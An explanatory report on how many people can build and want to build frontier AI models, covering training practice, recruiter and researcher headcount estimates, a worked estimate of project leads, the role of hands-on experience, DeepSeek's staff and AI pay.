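# Who can build advanced AI and who wants to: the scarcity of skilled people and its effects

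## What does building advanced AI require of people, and what do "could" and "want to" mean?

Modern AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models that developers train rather than write line by line. Developers feed a model a huge amount of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts that data well. A frontier model is among the most capable in existence when its developers make it. A frontier company trains frontier models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few people have the skill to do this work, and some of them do not want it to go ahead.

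Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, but definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining it as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted components. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the method now matters more than the scores. Members of the same group explained in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published in AI Frontiers, that forecasts of AGI can't be compared if the forecasters mean different things by it. The same problem affects any claim about who wants AGI. A person may want a machine as capable as a well-educated adult but dread superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people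 at nearly all intellectual work.

### What goes into a model

Progress in AI depends mainly on compute (the computing power developers use to train, test and run models), data (what the models learn from) and algorithms (the methods by which they learn). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt to AI progress would have to cover all three, because gains in one can make up for limits on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The largest training runs in 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

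Each input depends on skilled people. The *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025 by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, divides them into a software side, who curate data, design models and write training algorithms, and a hardware side, who design and make chips and run data centres. Staff then accounted for 29 to 49 percent of total costs at companies that trained frontier models. When people ask who could build AGI, they mostly mean the software side, along with the engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips working as one machine.

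### The making of a frontier model

Frontier companies disclose little about how they work, so the most detailed accounts come from developers somewhat behind them. One of the fullest is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi published the data, code and logs behind six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

The work begins with data. Engineers gather web pages, computer code and scientific writing, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to train the model on. The K2 team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main stage of training. Engineers need to know what a model will learn from a given text, and intuition is a poor guide. Research papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal material, because their narrow academic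 style is so unlike the varied text that models learn best from, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) by Hugging Face, a company that trains and distributes open models. Hugging Face thinks the best teams care more about data than about clever model design.

Next, the team tests its main choices on small models, because pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses most of the compute, and a team seldom has enough to do it twice. The K2 team at first planned for its largest model to process 67 million tokens at each step, close to what the Chinese company DeepSeek had used. It tested scaled-down versions of this amount on three small models and found that halving it lowered the training error by roughly 3 to 5 percent. On text the models had not seen, the gain was only about 1 percent or less, and one of the three got very slightly worse. The team still chose the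 smaller amount.

Judging how far to trust a result like that takes experience. Practitioners cited by Scher have found that many ideas that work in small models scale poorly, and Hugging Face had to restart one run after a trillion tokens even though the model had only 3 billion parameters. Mistakes on large models cost far more. According to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article about the hiring market on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), the computing for one full experiment on a large model costs tens of millions of yuan or more. According to the same article, companies that poach a researcher hope to get the training recipe, meaning the full set of choices about data, model design, settings and order of steps that makes a run work.

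Pretraining is as much an engineering problem as a scientific one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Meta scaled up. In the usual arrangement, one failed chip stops all the others. With 100,000 chips, a failure came every 18 minutes and a restart took up to 10, so only 44 percent of the time went to useful work. The engineers raised that to 80 percent by splitting the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that one group could restart while the others carried on.

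Some faulty machines keep running and return wrong numbers, which is harder to notice than a crash. On a job of about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. One investigation led to 32 parameters, out of 2 trillion, whose values had suddenly shot up. OpenAI had a similar problem with its GPT-4.5 model, where a rare bug in a summing function silently corrupted results, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. That run was also too large for any single cluster of chips, according to the company's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

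Smaller projects hit these problems too. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that, in the project to train the open model Apertus, an occasional fault in Nvidia's compiler became a near-certain crash at start-up once a job spanned enough chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) mentions another project in which a data-loading bottleneck stretched start-up to more than eight hours. Even a brilliant theorist would make little progress on such problems without a feel for large computer systems.

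Training can also go wrong when the chips are working properly. During the K2 team's main run, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, repeatedly spiked. The standard response was to resume from the last saved copy. Late in the first phase of the run, the loss rose to roughly twenty times its normal level, and replays from the last copy kept spiking in nearly the same place until the team went back about 3,500 steps. A little later, the run resumed more than forty times from one saved copy before a deeper rollback got it past the problem. The team deliberately left such cases to an engineer, who had to rewind far enough to avoid repeating the fault without discarding too much good training. The team rolled this model back 40 times during pretraining.

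*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open model, describes a single spike in the entire run and credits monitoring tools that exposed three recurring kinds of instability early. The comparison only suggests that skill explains the difference, because the two models differ in design and training method, and the K2 team suspects its own learning-rate schedule.

Post-training turns the raw model into something useful. The K2 team trained five copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Each copy specialised in one area, such as search or scientific reasoning, and the team then merged them. This work requires people who can design tasks and scoring rules that reward the right thing, and who notice when training has stalled. When the team applied its mathematics recipe to its smallest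 model, the variety in the model's outputs collapsed, and other small models began to produce repetitive text. Good post-training can also replace some pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that newer methods could match GPT-4.5's overall performance with about $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million, although the experiments needed to find such methods also use compute.

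Teams also test their models throughout this process. Tests showed that the K2 team's merged model struggled with unfamiliar software formats, and the team addressed this in a last round of training. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a team will see progress that isn't real. Even without leaks, tests often overstate how well a system performs in real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap.

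### Leads, contributors and practitioners

No one person does all this, and the people involved are not interchangeable. A lead is someone who could direct the training of a frontier model, given money, compute and a team. One example is Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who worked closely on its Gemini models and in 2025 took charge of Seed, the AI model division of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. A contributor could do skilled technical work within such a project but not direct it. Cheng Ye'an was a core contributor to the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-4.5 models, and an industry insider told reporters that he later moved to its rival Moonshot, where he worked mainly on post-training for coding. A practitioner, such as an engineer who further trains an open model on a hospital's X-ray images, can adapt and apply existing models but has not helped to build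 a frontier one.

In practice, it is hard to say exactly who could build advanced AI. *K2-Horizon* ends with a list of some ninety names, sorted by area of work, with a lead underlined for most areas. Someone who can run the data work for a project like that may not be able to run the whole project, and nobody finds out until they try. The standard also rises over time, so a person who could have directed the training of the best model of 2023 may fall well short of what the best model of 2026 requires.

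### Three meanings of "could"

In its plainest sense, "could build AGI" means that a person could do it alone, and almost nobody could. Small teams may be able to rebuild models that already exist. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports that Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought OpenAI could by then rebuild GPT-4 with perhaps five to ten people. Hugging Face reckons that two or three people could pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. Both estimates are for teams that already have the compute, and the largest Llama 3 model needed 16,000 chips. Paino's colleague Daniel Selsam pointed out that a thing becomes much easier once people know it is possible, and nobody at the frontier has that advantage. A lone developer can cheaply copy some abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs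 of a stronger one, but the stronger model must already exist.

A more useful sense of "could" is that a person could build advanced AI as part of a team with money and compute. Recruiters and investors pay for this ability, and leads and contributors "can" build frontier models in this sense.

In the loosest sense, people "could" build advanced AI if they would be able to after a year or two of learning. The Council of Economic Advisers counted degrees instead of jobs to include such people, because someone with a background in machine learning may now work in finance and could switch. Formal training may not be necessary, since OpenAI has hired researchers straight out of high school. But a relevant degree shows only that someone might become a contributor, and gives very little indication of whether they would ever become a lead. Much of the disagreement over numbers comes from how "could"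 is defined. Scher cites estimates ranging from thousands of people to tens of millions.

### Four meanings of "want"

"Want to" is just as ambiguous. People can think the world would be better with AGI but do nothing to build it. They can also be willing to work on it without much of a view on whether it would be good. 华尔街见闻 describes young Chinese researchers who see a part in training a top model mainly as leverage for their careers. Others want to lead the work, and headhunters appeal to this by offering them the chance to run the whole effort in China instead of staying at OpenAI as one of several hundred top researchers. Some people work on AGI only because others will build it anyway, and they might well prefer that nobody did. Hugging Face began its first large model partly from a milder worry of this kind, that only a few companies would end up with the knowledge.

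These attitudes respond to different things. Scher guesses that an international agreement making some frontier research illegal would cut the effort going into it to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Such a law would make people less willing to do the work without changing their skill or, perhaps, their opinions. Those who had joined only because others were racing ahead might be relieved.

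### Able, willing, both or neither

People fall into four groups according to whether they are able and willing to build advanced AI. "Able" here means able to do so as part of a team with money and compute, and "willing" means willing to work on frontier models, whatever the motive.

Most people are neither able nor willing to build advanced AI. Wu Yonghui is able and willing, though ByteDance's founder took eight months to recruit him. 华尔街见闻's closest example of someone willing but unable is Wu's predecessor at Seed, Zhu Wenjia, a senior engineer who had long worked on search, recommendation and advertising systems but had never built a large model. The article concludes that the work needs someone who has done it before, but it does so in hindsight, and one change of manager is thin evidence.

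It is harder to find clear cases of people who could build a frontier model but don't want to, because they leave no proof that they could have built one. Turning down a job does not show that someone is unwilling to build models. One ByteDance researcher regularly refuses a rival's offers because he thinks its teams are badly organised, but he still builds models at ByteDance.

Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an institution that may be able to build advanced AI but isn't trying to. It has trained models for years and aims to fill gaps in what others offer, such as good small models that run on a phone or laptop. It also advises readers that they may not need to train a model. Its ability to build a frontier model is an inference, since SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters and the much larger BLOOM took dozens of contributors and a year of work. ByteDance in 2024 was nearer to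 the opposite case. It was eager for a breakthrough and could pay for one, but no one in charge of Seed had built a large model.

An institution can move from one group to another by hiring one person, and its staff don't have to share its aims. Hugging Face's engineers, for example, are free to leave for a frontier company.

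## How many people could build it?

Probably a few hundred people could direct the training of a frontier model today, and several thousand more could do skilled work under them. Nobody has counted either group directly. Published figures range from a couple of hundred people to tens of millions, and the smallest come from people who recruit.

### What recruiters think

The best-known estimate comes from Naveen Rao, who ran generative AI at the software company Databricks. He told the Wall Street Journal in early 2024 that he thought there might be only a couple of hundred qualified people, meaning job candidates who had trained large language models from scratch or who could help with hard problems such as hallucination, when a model states falsehoods as fact. The news site OODA Loop reproduces the passage.

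Sources have used the same number for different groups. Sloan (2024), in *‘Craziest talent war I’ve ever seen’*, used it for people with experience in training large language models and troubleshooting new AI platforms. A later opinion essay, The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, used it for people with the expertise to train cutting-edge models. Someone who can reduce hallucination in an existing model may never have trained one, and someone who has trained a small model from scratch may not know how to run a job on 100,000 chips.

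Rao returned to the subject in December 2024, in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started*. The interviewer asked whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and Rao said "Yeah". He was only agreeing to the interviewer's number as a ceiling, so the two interviews don't show that the pool grew from 200 to 1,000 within a year. He expected more people to learn to build and manage the infrastructure, but he thought top researchers would stay as rare as top basketball players. Rao was closely involved in hiring at Databricks and saw more of the market than most people do. But he didn't cite a count in either interview, and a recruiter's sense of scarcity depends on who is looking for a job and what the company can offer them.

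In 2026, a headhunter in China called York described an even narrower group. He told reporters for an article on 华尔街见闻 that 200 people in the country could lead large-scale pretraining. If York and Rao were both right, China alone now has as many such people as Rao thought the world had two years earlier. The pool may have grown, the two men may have used different standards, or both may have just picked a round number.

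According to a source in ByteDance's personnel department, the company drew up a list of at most a few hundred people when it began to target core researchers in 2024. The list is slightly better evidence than a remark because someone had to name each person, but the company chose the names to suit its own needs.

York's figure of 200 makes sense only if it covers leads, rather than everyone in China who does skilled work on frontier models. Nearly 70 key technical people left ByteDance's Seed division in 2025 alone, according to the same article. If China had only 200 skilled people, that would have been about a third of them.

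### How many people one model takes

Technical reports usually name the people who worked on a model. The 2023 paper on Meta's first LLaMA model had 14 authors, according to The Blaze, and the 2026 K2-Horizon report names about 90 people. Lists from companies at or near the frontier are longer. DeepSeek's 2024 report on V3 names about 200 people, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 about 280, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 more than 3,000.

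OpenAI's list alone was therefore longer than the worldwide total Rao gave a year later. Most of those 280 people probably didn't meet his standard. If they did, his number was too low.

The lists overcount in some ways. DeepSeek's includes data annotators as well as business and compliance staff, and some of the people on it had already left the company. Readers also can't tell from a list of 3,000 names who made the important decisions.

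The lists also leave people out. LLaMA's 14 authors relied on other Meta engineers to keep the machines running and on software that still others had written. Adding the lists together wouldn't give a correct total either, because it would count people who changed companies twice, such as Cheng Ye'an, who went from Zhipu to Moonshot. The lists are good evidence that a frontier model now takes a team of a hundred or more, but they are little help in estimating how many such teams the world could staff.

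### The staff of frontier companies

A company's head count is an upper limit on how many of its employees could build advanced AI. At the end of 2023, Anthropic had 300 employees, up from 85 at the start of the year, and OpenAI had 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

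Anthropic's staff thus grew almost eighteenfold in about three years, but the number of people there who can train a model surely grew by much less. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the companies' open roles in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work, which includes helping customers to adopt the products, made up 31 percent at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent. Openings are an imperfect guide to existing staff, since one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, but they suggest that a company's total headcount is becoming a less reliable measure of its research strength each year.

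Comparing companies is harder still. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database on AI companies, collects reports of full-time permanent staff from company statements and the press. It counts only the main AI division of a company like Google, so its figures include OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters but leave out many of their counterparts at Google. New figures also appear irregularly, so when Epoch AI needed current numbers for OpenAI and Anthropic, it assumed that each had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

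Different methods can also give different headcounts for the same company. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having far fewer staff than Google DeepMind, but in August 2025 LinkedIn showed about 6,500 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. LinkedIn's counts rely on what people write about themselves, and its number for OpenAI was probably too high.

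### A search through three million employees

Skilled people may also work where frontier companies don't usually look. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, searched for them at consulting firms, which employ huge numbers of technical staff and hire them out to clients. Coefficient Giving funded the search, hoping to find people for AI safety projects.

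The team collected names of firms from web searches, personal contacts, a business database and the affiliations on research papers. After screening 2,121 organisations, it kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting. These firms had about 3,269,000 employees in total. Most were small (284 had fewer than 100 employees), but 20 had at least 10,000 each.

To qualify, an employee had to be able to build and train a model like GPT-2 from start to finish, turn a written method into working code, find out why training had gone wrong, and put new research into practice. GPT-2 is a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, so this standard is much lower than frontier work requires. It is also odd in one respect, because the instructions for judging CVs excluded people who mainly programmed chips or ran machine-learning systems without designing models, even though training a frontier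 model depends on such engineers.

Two people read 585 LinkedIn CVs and judged 153 qualified. The team then tested keyword filters and language models against those judgments and combined the best six in one statistical model. Three were language models, which processed around 250,000 profiles. For the largest firms, the team had only counts of LinkedIn profiles that matched certain keywords, so it generated artificial employee records to fit those counts.

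The estimate was 1,121 qualified people, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165. That is about one employee in 2,900. An estimated 2.6 percent of staff at small firms were qualified, compared with almost none at the largest firms. The method found nobody qualified at 126 firms.

The estimate relies on an assumption as well as counting. On the test CVs, the combined method caught 79 percent of the qualified people and wrongly accepted 7.4 percent of the rest. In a group of 3.27 million people, that error rate would produce about 240,000 false matches. To deal with this, the team started with an assumption about how common qualified people are in firms of each size, then used the CVs to adjust it. The assumed share averaged 10 percent for firms with fewer than 100 staff and 0.1 percent for firms with more than 10,000.

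These assumptions matter a great deal. In a small firm, an employee whom the method accepts has about a 54 percent chance of being qualified:

0.10 × 0.79 / (0.10 × 0.79 + 0.90 × 0.074) ≈ 0.54

In a giant firm, where the first number is 0.001 instead of 0.10, the chance is about 1 percent. The full model does better for a CV that all six methods accept, but the direction is the same. So the total for the giant firms, about 400 people, depends heavily on what the team assumed before it looked at the data.

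The team also tried the method on organizations whose staff it knew something about. The method found few or no qualified people at the clothing company Patagonia and the British Museum, as it should. But it also found only 9 among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which Schons and colleagues call implausibly low, and 96 among OpenAI's 6,500. The three language models had accepted between 397 and 845 of the OpenAI profiles. Much of the drop probably came from the starting assumption that only 1 percent of staff at a company of that size would be qualified. That may be fair for a consulting firm, but it is badly wrong for OpenAI.

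LinkedIn also misses people, especially outside the West, and the search for firms was only in English. A Chinese headhunter told 华尔街见闻 that recruitment sites show thousands of ordinary programmers but sometimes fewer than five people who work on large models. The figure of 1,121 is best read as somewhere from a few hundred to a few thousand.

A practical test gives more direct evidence of skill, though on a tiny scale. The team approached 97 companies, of which 20 applied and eight took part in a three-day trial in July and August 2025. Each used the equivalent of two full-time people to implement a method that makes a model unlearn information in stages and add it to an existing research codebase. Three companies scored above 90 percent, two earned a conditional recommendation, and three failed. AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30 to 40 percent, but both models are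 now more than a year out of date.

Some consultants can do demanding research engineering, but we can't estimate how common they are from eight firms that chose to apply and presumably sent good people. Even the best firms wanted a senior researcher from outside to decide what the work was for and take responsibility for its direction. The search found possible contributors to frontier projects, but there is little reason to think it found people who could lead them.

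### Wider counts

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had 25,677 authors in 2025. That figure counts people who do research, but most have never worked on a frontier model, and many study theory or apply existing methods to subjects such as medicine. The count also leaves out engineers who keep large training runs going but never publish.

Earlier counts varied just as widely. In 2017 the New York Times reported an estimate by Element AI, a Canadian company, that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI research. That year the Chinese company Tencent put the number of AI researchers and practitioners at about 300,000, including people still at university. Element AI later counted about 22,400 authors at 21 leading conferences in 2018, fewer than NeurIPS alone had in 2025. The research field has grown since then, but the number of people who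 could lead a frontier project may not have grown as fast, because it also depends on how many such projects there are to learn from.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the widest range. It roughly estimates how many people inspectors would have to watch if governments restricted AI research, from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and everyone who works for an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable overall. Inspectors have good reason to count broadly, since missing one capable person could matter more than watching ten harmless ones. An employer who needs someone to run pretraining next month would find almost no one suitable on the same list.

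| Estimate | Who it covers | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple of hundred | People worldwide who had trained large language models from scratch or could help with problems such as hallucination | Early 2024 | Rao's impression, in OODA Loop |
| 200 | People in China who can lead large-scale pretraining | 2026 | A headhunter's impression, in 华尔街见闻 |
| Under 1,000 | Researchers who can build a new frontier model | December 2024 | Rao's "yeah" to a number in a question from The Verge |
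| 1,121 (252 to 3,165) | Staff of 403 consulting firms who could train a small language model from scratch | August 2025 | CVs, keyword totals and starting assumptions, in Schons and colleagues |
| About 5,300 | All employees of Anthropic | September 2026 | A company filing, in EconoTimes |
| 25,677 | NeurIPS authors | 2025 | A count of authors |
| Tens of thousands | People relevant to frontier AI development | 2026 | A judgment by Scher |
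| Tens of millions | All software engineers and AI chip company staff | 2025 | A rough estimate by Scher and colleagues |

The most reliable counts in the table, of Anthropic's staff and NeurIPS authors, include many people who could not build a frontier model. The estimates that most directly answer the question are the impressions of two men who recruit. Their estimates could be right, since a good headhunter may know most of the relevant people by name, but nobody outside recruiting can check them.

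### A worked estimate

One way to check them is to start with company headcounts and narrow down. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had about 6,500 on LinkedIn in August 2025. Together, these three best-known frontier companies had about 18,300 people, though the dates don't match and the LinkedIn numbers are rough.

The next steps need three shares that the companies don't publish. The values below are assumptions:

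- Half of the staff are technical, which leaves 9,150 people.
- Of the technical staff, 30 percent work on training models, including the data, the experiments and the large computer systems. That leaves about 2,750.
- Of those, 5 percent could direct the training of a frontier model. That leaves about 140.

Together, the first two shares imply that 15 percent of all staff work on training. Denain and Hutcheson's figures for research openings, 7 and 12 percent, give a somewhat lower estimate of 1,300 to 2,200 people. But the companies were hiring heavily in sales at the time, and some engineers who work on training probably hold jobs that don't count as research, so 15 percent is plausible.

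There is much less evidence for the last share. A headhunter in 华尔街见闻 says each large Chinese company has about 10 to 20 people who earn more than ten million yuan (roughly $1.4 million) a year and whose moves the whole industry notices. Leads would make up 1 to 2 percent of the training staff at the three frontier companies if each had that many, and about 7 percent if the three had 200 in total, as many as York sees in China. Five percent lies between these two estimates.

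Changing one share at a time shows which matters most.

| Assumed share | Low | Central | High | Resulting number of leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, out of all staff | 40% | 50% | 60% | 110 to 165 |
| People who work on training, out of technical staff | 20% | 30% | 40% | 92 to 183 |
| People who could lead, out of those who work on training | 1% | 5% | 10% | 27 to 275 |

The last share can change the estimate tenfold, while the other two change it by a factor of two or less. Errors in the head counts also matter less than the last share. Even if OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both doubled in size since August 2025, the central estimate would rise only to about 235. The estimate is 15 with all three shares at their low values and about 440 with all three at their high values.

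These numbers exclude Meta, xAI, every Chinese company and anyone who has left the industry. Adding York's 200 for China to the central estimate brings the total to about 340, and including the remaining companies would raise it further. A world total of several hundred leads is below Rao's ceiling of 1,000, but it only weakly supports the recruiters' estimates, because one of those estimates helped to set the 5 percent.

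The estimate for contributors is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the last share. Around 2,600 people at the three companies would work on training without being able to direct it, and other companies must employ thousands more if their teams are close to the size of their contributor lists. The estimate for leads depends on how many experienced deputies could take over a whole project.

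## Why are there so few?

People learn to direct the training of a frontier model by helping to train one, and few organisations can afford to train one. That is probably the main reason so few people can do it. Raw ability seems to be much more common than experience, though the evidence is indirect. Some researchers' very high pay shows that companies find experienced people hard to hire, but it doesn't show how much better those people are than the next-best candidates.

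### Learning on the job

A university can teach the mathematics behind a language model and have students train a small one, but it can't give them experience with a computing job that runs on tens of thousands of chips. Some of the hardest problems, such as the silent hardware faults that Meta's engineers had to trace, rarely arise in smaller jobs. Promising ideas are also hard to judge without large machines, so a student with eight chips could have a major one and never find out that it was good. A team from the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances had historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

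The number of places to learn may be shrinking. Allen, a partner at the Chinese recruitment firm Bosi Talent, sees fewer teams continuing to build their own general-purpose models, according to Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026). He thinks only about a dozen companies in China can keep spending heavily on pretraining, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). If each of them trained two major models a year and let five people make the important decisions on each, there would be about 120 places a year nationwide, and many of the same people would fill them every time.

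Companies have good reason to keep choosing the same people. According to 华尔街见闻, a training run that goes in the wrong direction can waste far more money than several researchers earn. The same article describes Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. By 2024 he had worked on every stage from data to finished product and had trained models on more than 4,000 chips, when few people had experience with even 1,000. After he left to start a company, so many investors approached him that he turned most of them away. Liu may be exceptionally talented, but he also needed access to someone else's chips to gain that experience.

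Demand can rise much faster than people can gain this experience. Two years before the article appeared, Chinese companies paid doctoral interns about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) a month on average. The largest companies now pay some of them 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Such pay will draw more students into the field, but it doesn't create more large training runs for them to learn on.

The economist Marko Terviö described a similar problem in *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009). In some industries, nobody can tell how good beginners are until they have done the job. A company that hires beginners pays for the failures, but when one succeeds, rivals notice and bid up the wage. Companies therefore try out too few beginners and pay too much for people who have already proved themselves. Long contracts and shares that staff forfeit if they leave can reduce the problem, and AI companies use such shares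 heavily.

Matt Ward, who leads recruiting at the coding-tool company Cursor, starts by assuming that only 50 people in the world can do a given job well, then pursues those 50, according to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026). He may be right, but a company that considers only people with a track record will never find out whether anyone else could do the job.

Wei Xiaokang, who used to run recruiting at ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan, gives the best support for the view that access is scarcer than talent. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024, Chinese companies paid new PhDs with no experience three to four million yuan a year. By 2026, some graduates with papers at top conferences and internships at leading model developers could hardly get an interview, according to 凤凰网科技's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026). Wei believes that people who can open up a new direction will always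 be scarce, but he thinks the top 100 people in general-purpose models are already more than the market needs, because only a few companies are still competing.

That is hard to reconcile with the fierce bidding that other recruiters describe. The most likely explanation is that employers have become choosier. ChinaTechNews reports that they now focus on people who joined a leading lab straight from a top university and then delivered whole projects under commercial pressure. The graduates Wei describes may be just as able, but they have no opportunity to show it.

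### Know-how that moves with people

Much of what experienced people know is tacit knowledge, which is gained by doing and hard to write down. A technical report describes the choices that worked but usually leaves out most of the failures and the hunches that led the team to try one fix before another. 华尔街见闻 compares AI with the early semiconductor industry, where process settings and manufacturing tricks were too intricate to describe fully in patents. Even complete notes would be a poor substitute for running the experiments, because much of the skill lies in choosing what to try next.

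Companies therefore acquire this knowledge by hiring people who have it. In 2024, ByteDance recruited Zhou Chang from Alibaba, where he had led pretraining of models that handle images as well as text. According to the same article, his arrival quickly led to a breakthrough in ByteDance's work on such models and laid the basis for its video generator, Seedance, though this account gives him a lot of credit for a team's work. Companies also learn some of this knowledge without hiring anyone, because candidates describe their employers' methods in job interviews.

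Secrets also leak through the products themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or the training methods. Their system scored 80.3 percent on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2, and may have used only about half as much compute.

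Language models show the same pattern. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), several companies produced their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. Since January 2026, the best models whose parameters anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

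Rivals catch up too quickly for an unpublished recipe to be the main obstacle. But the companies that copied o1 already had experienced teams and thousands of chips, and the academics were specialists in protein structure, so we can't infer much from their success about how able newcomers would do. Copying also takes a lot of compute. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could look up what works.

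In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to measure the value of each company's private know-how. They compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated how much of the variation came from training compute, progress shared across the field, lasting differences between companies, and factors specific to each model. Across all the models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation and the companies' own methods about 14 percent. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance.

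This supports the view that access to compute matters more than secret methods. It doesn't show that skill is unimportant, because every company near the frontier has skilled people. If all of them can make good use of a hundred thousand chips, that ability won't show up as a difference between them, and the statistics will link better results to chips rather than skill.

### The people behind DeepSeek

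DeepSeek is a partial test of whether people can learn frontier work only at an established frontier company. The Chinese company was founded in 2023, and its R1 model startled the American industry in January 2025. Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people behind it in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution. They used OpenAlex, a public database of research papers.

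DeepSeek's first five papers credited 223 people. Zegart and Johnston found past or present affiliations for 201 of them, and 111 had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had a tie to an American institution, but 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States. Thirty-one people, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, contributed to all five papers.

A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two papers and brought the total to 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. That group included 10 of the Key Team, which still had 31 members.

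So a company can reach the frontier, or very near it, with a staff trained mostly outside the American companies that led the field, but it still needs money. DeepSeek's widely repeated figure of $6 million covered only the final training run of one model, and Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates of nearly half a billion dollars for the true compute costs. DeepSeek had the chips and let its staff use them. Universities and companies around the world may have many equally capable people who never got that chance, but we can't estimate how many from a study of one successful company, because it leaves out everyone who got the chance and failed.

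Zegart and Johnston also disputed the idea that DeepSeek had succeeded with untested young researchers. DeepSeek's median author had 249 citations, and the median for its core group, the Key Team, was 501. OpenAI's report on o1 lists 265 authors, with a median of 338. Only the Key Team's median exceeds OpenAI's, and a fair comparison would have set that team against OpenAI's own core group.

The database also seems to have confused some of DeepSeek's authors with other people of the same name, since it places them at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. Such errors would exaggerate the foreign ties and citation counts. They would not weaken the finding that most of these people trained in China, and might mean that the true share is higher.

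### What companies pay

The most reliable figure on pay comes from Anthropic's prospectus. The company spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is almost $1.3 million a year for the average employee, but the average includes people in sales and administration and doesn't show how much more the top researchers get.

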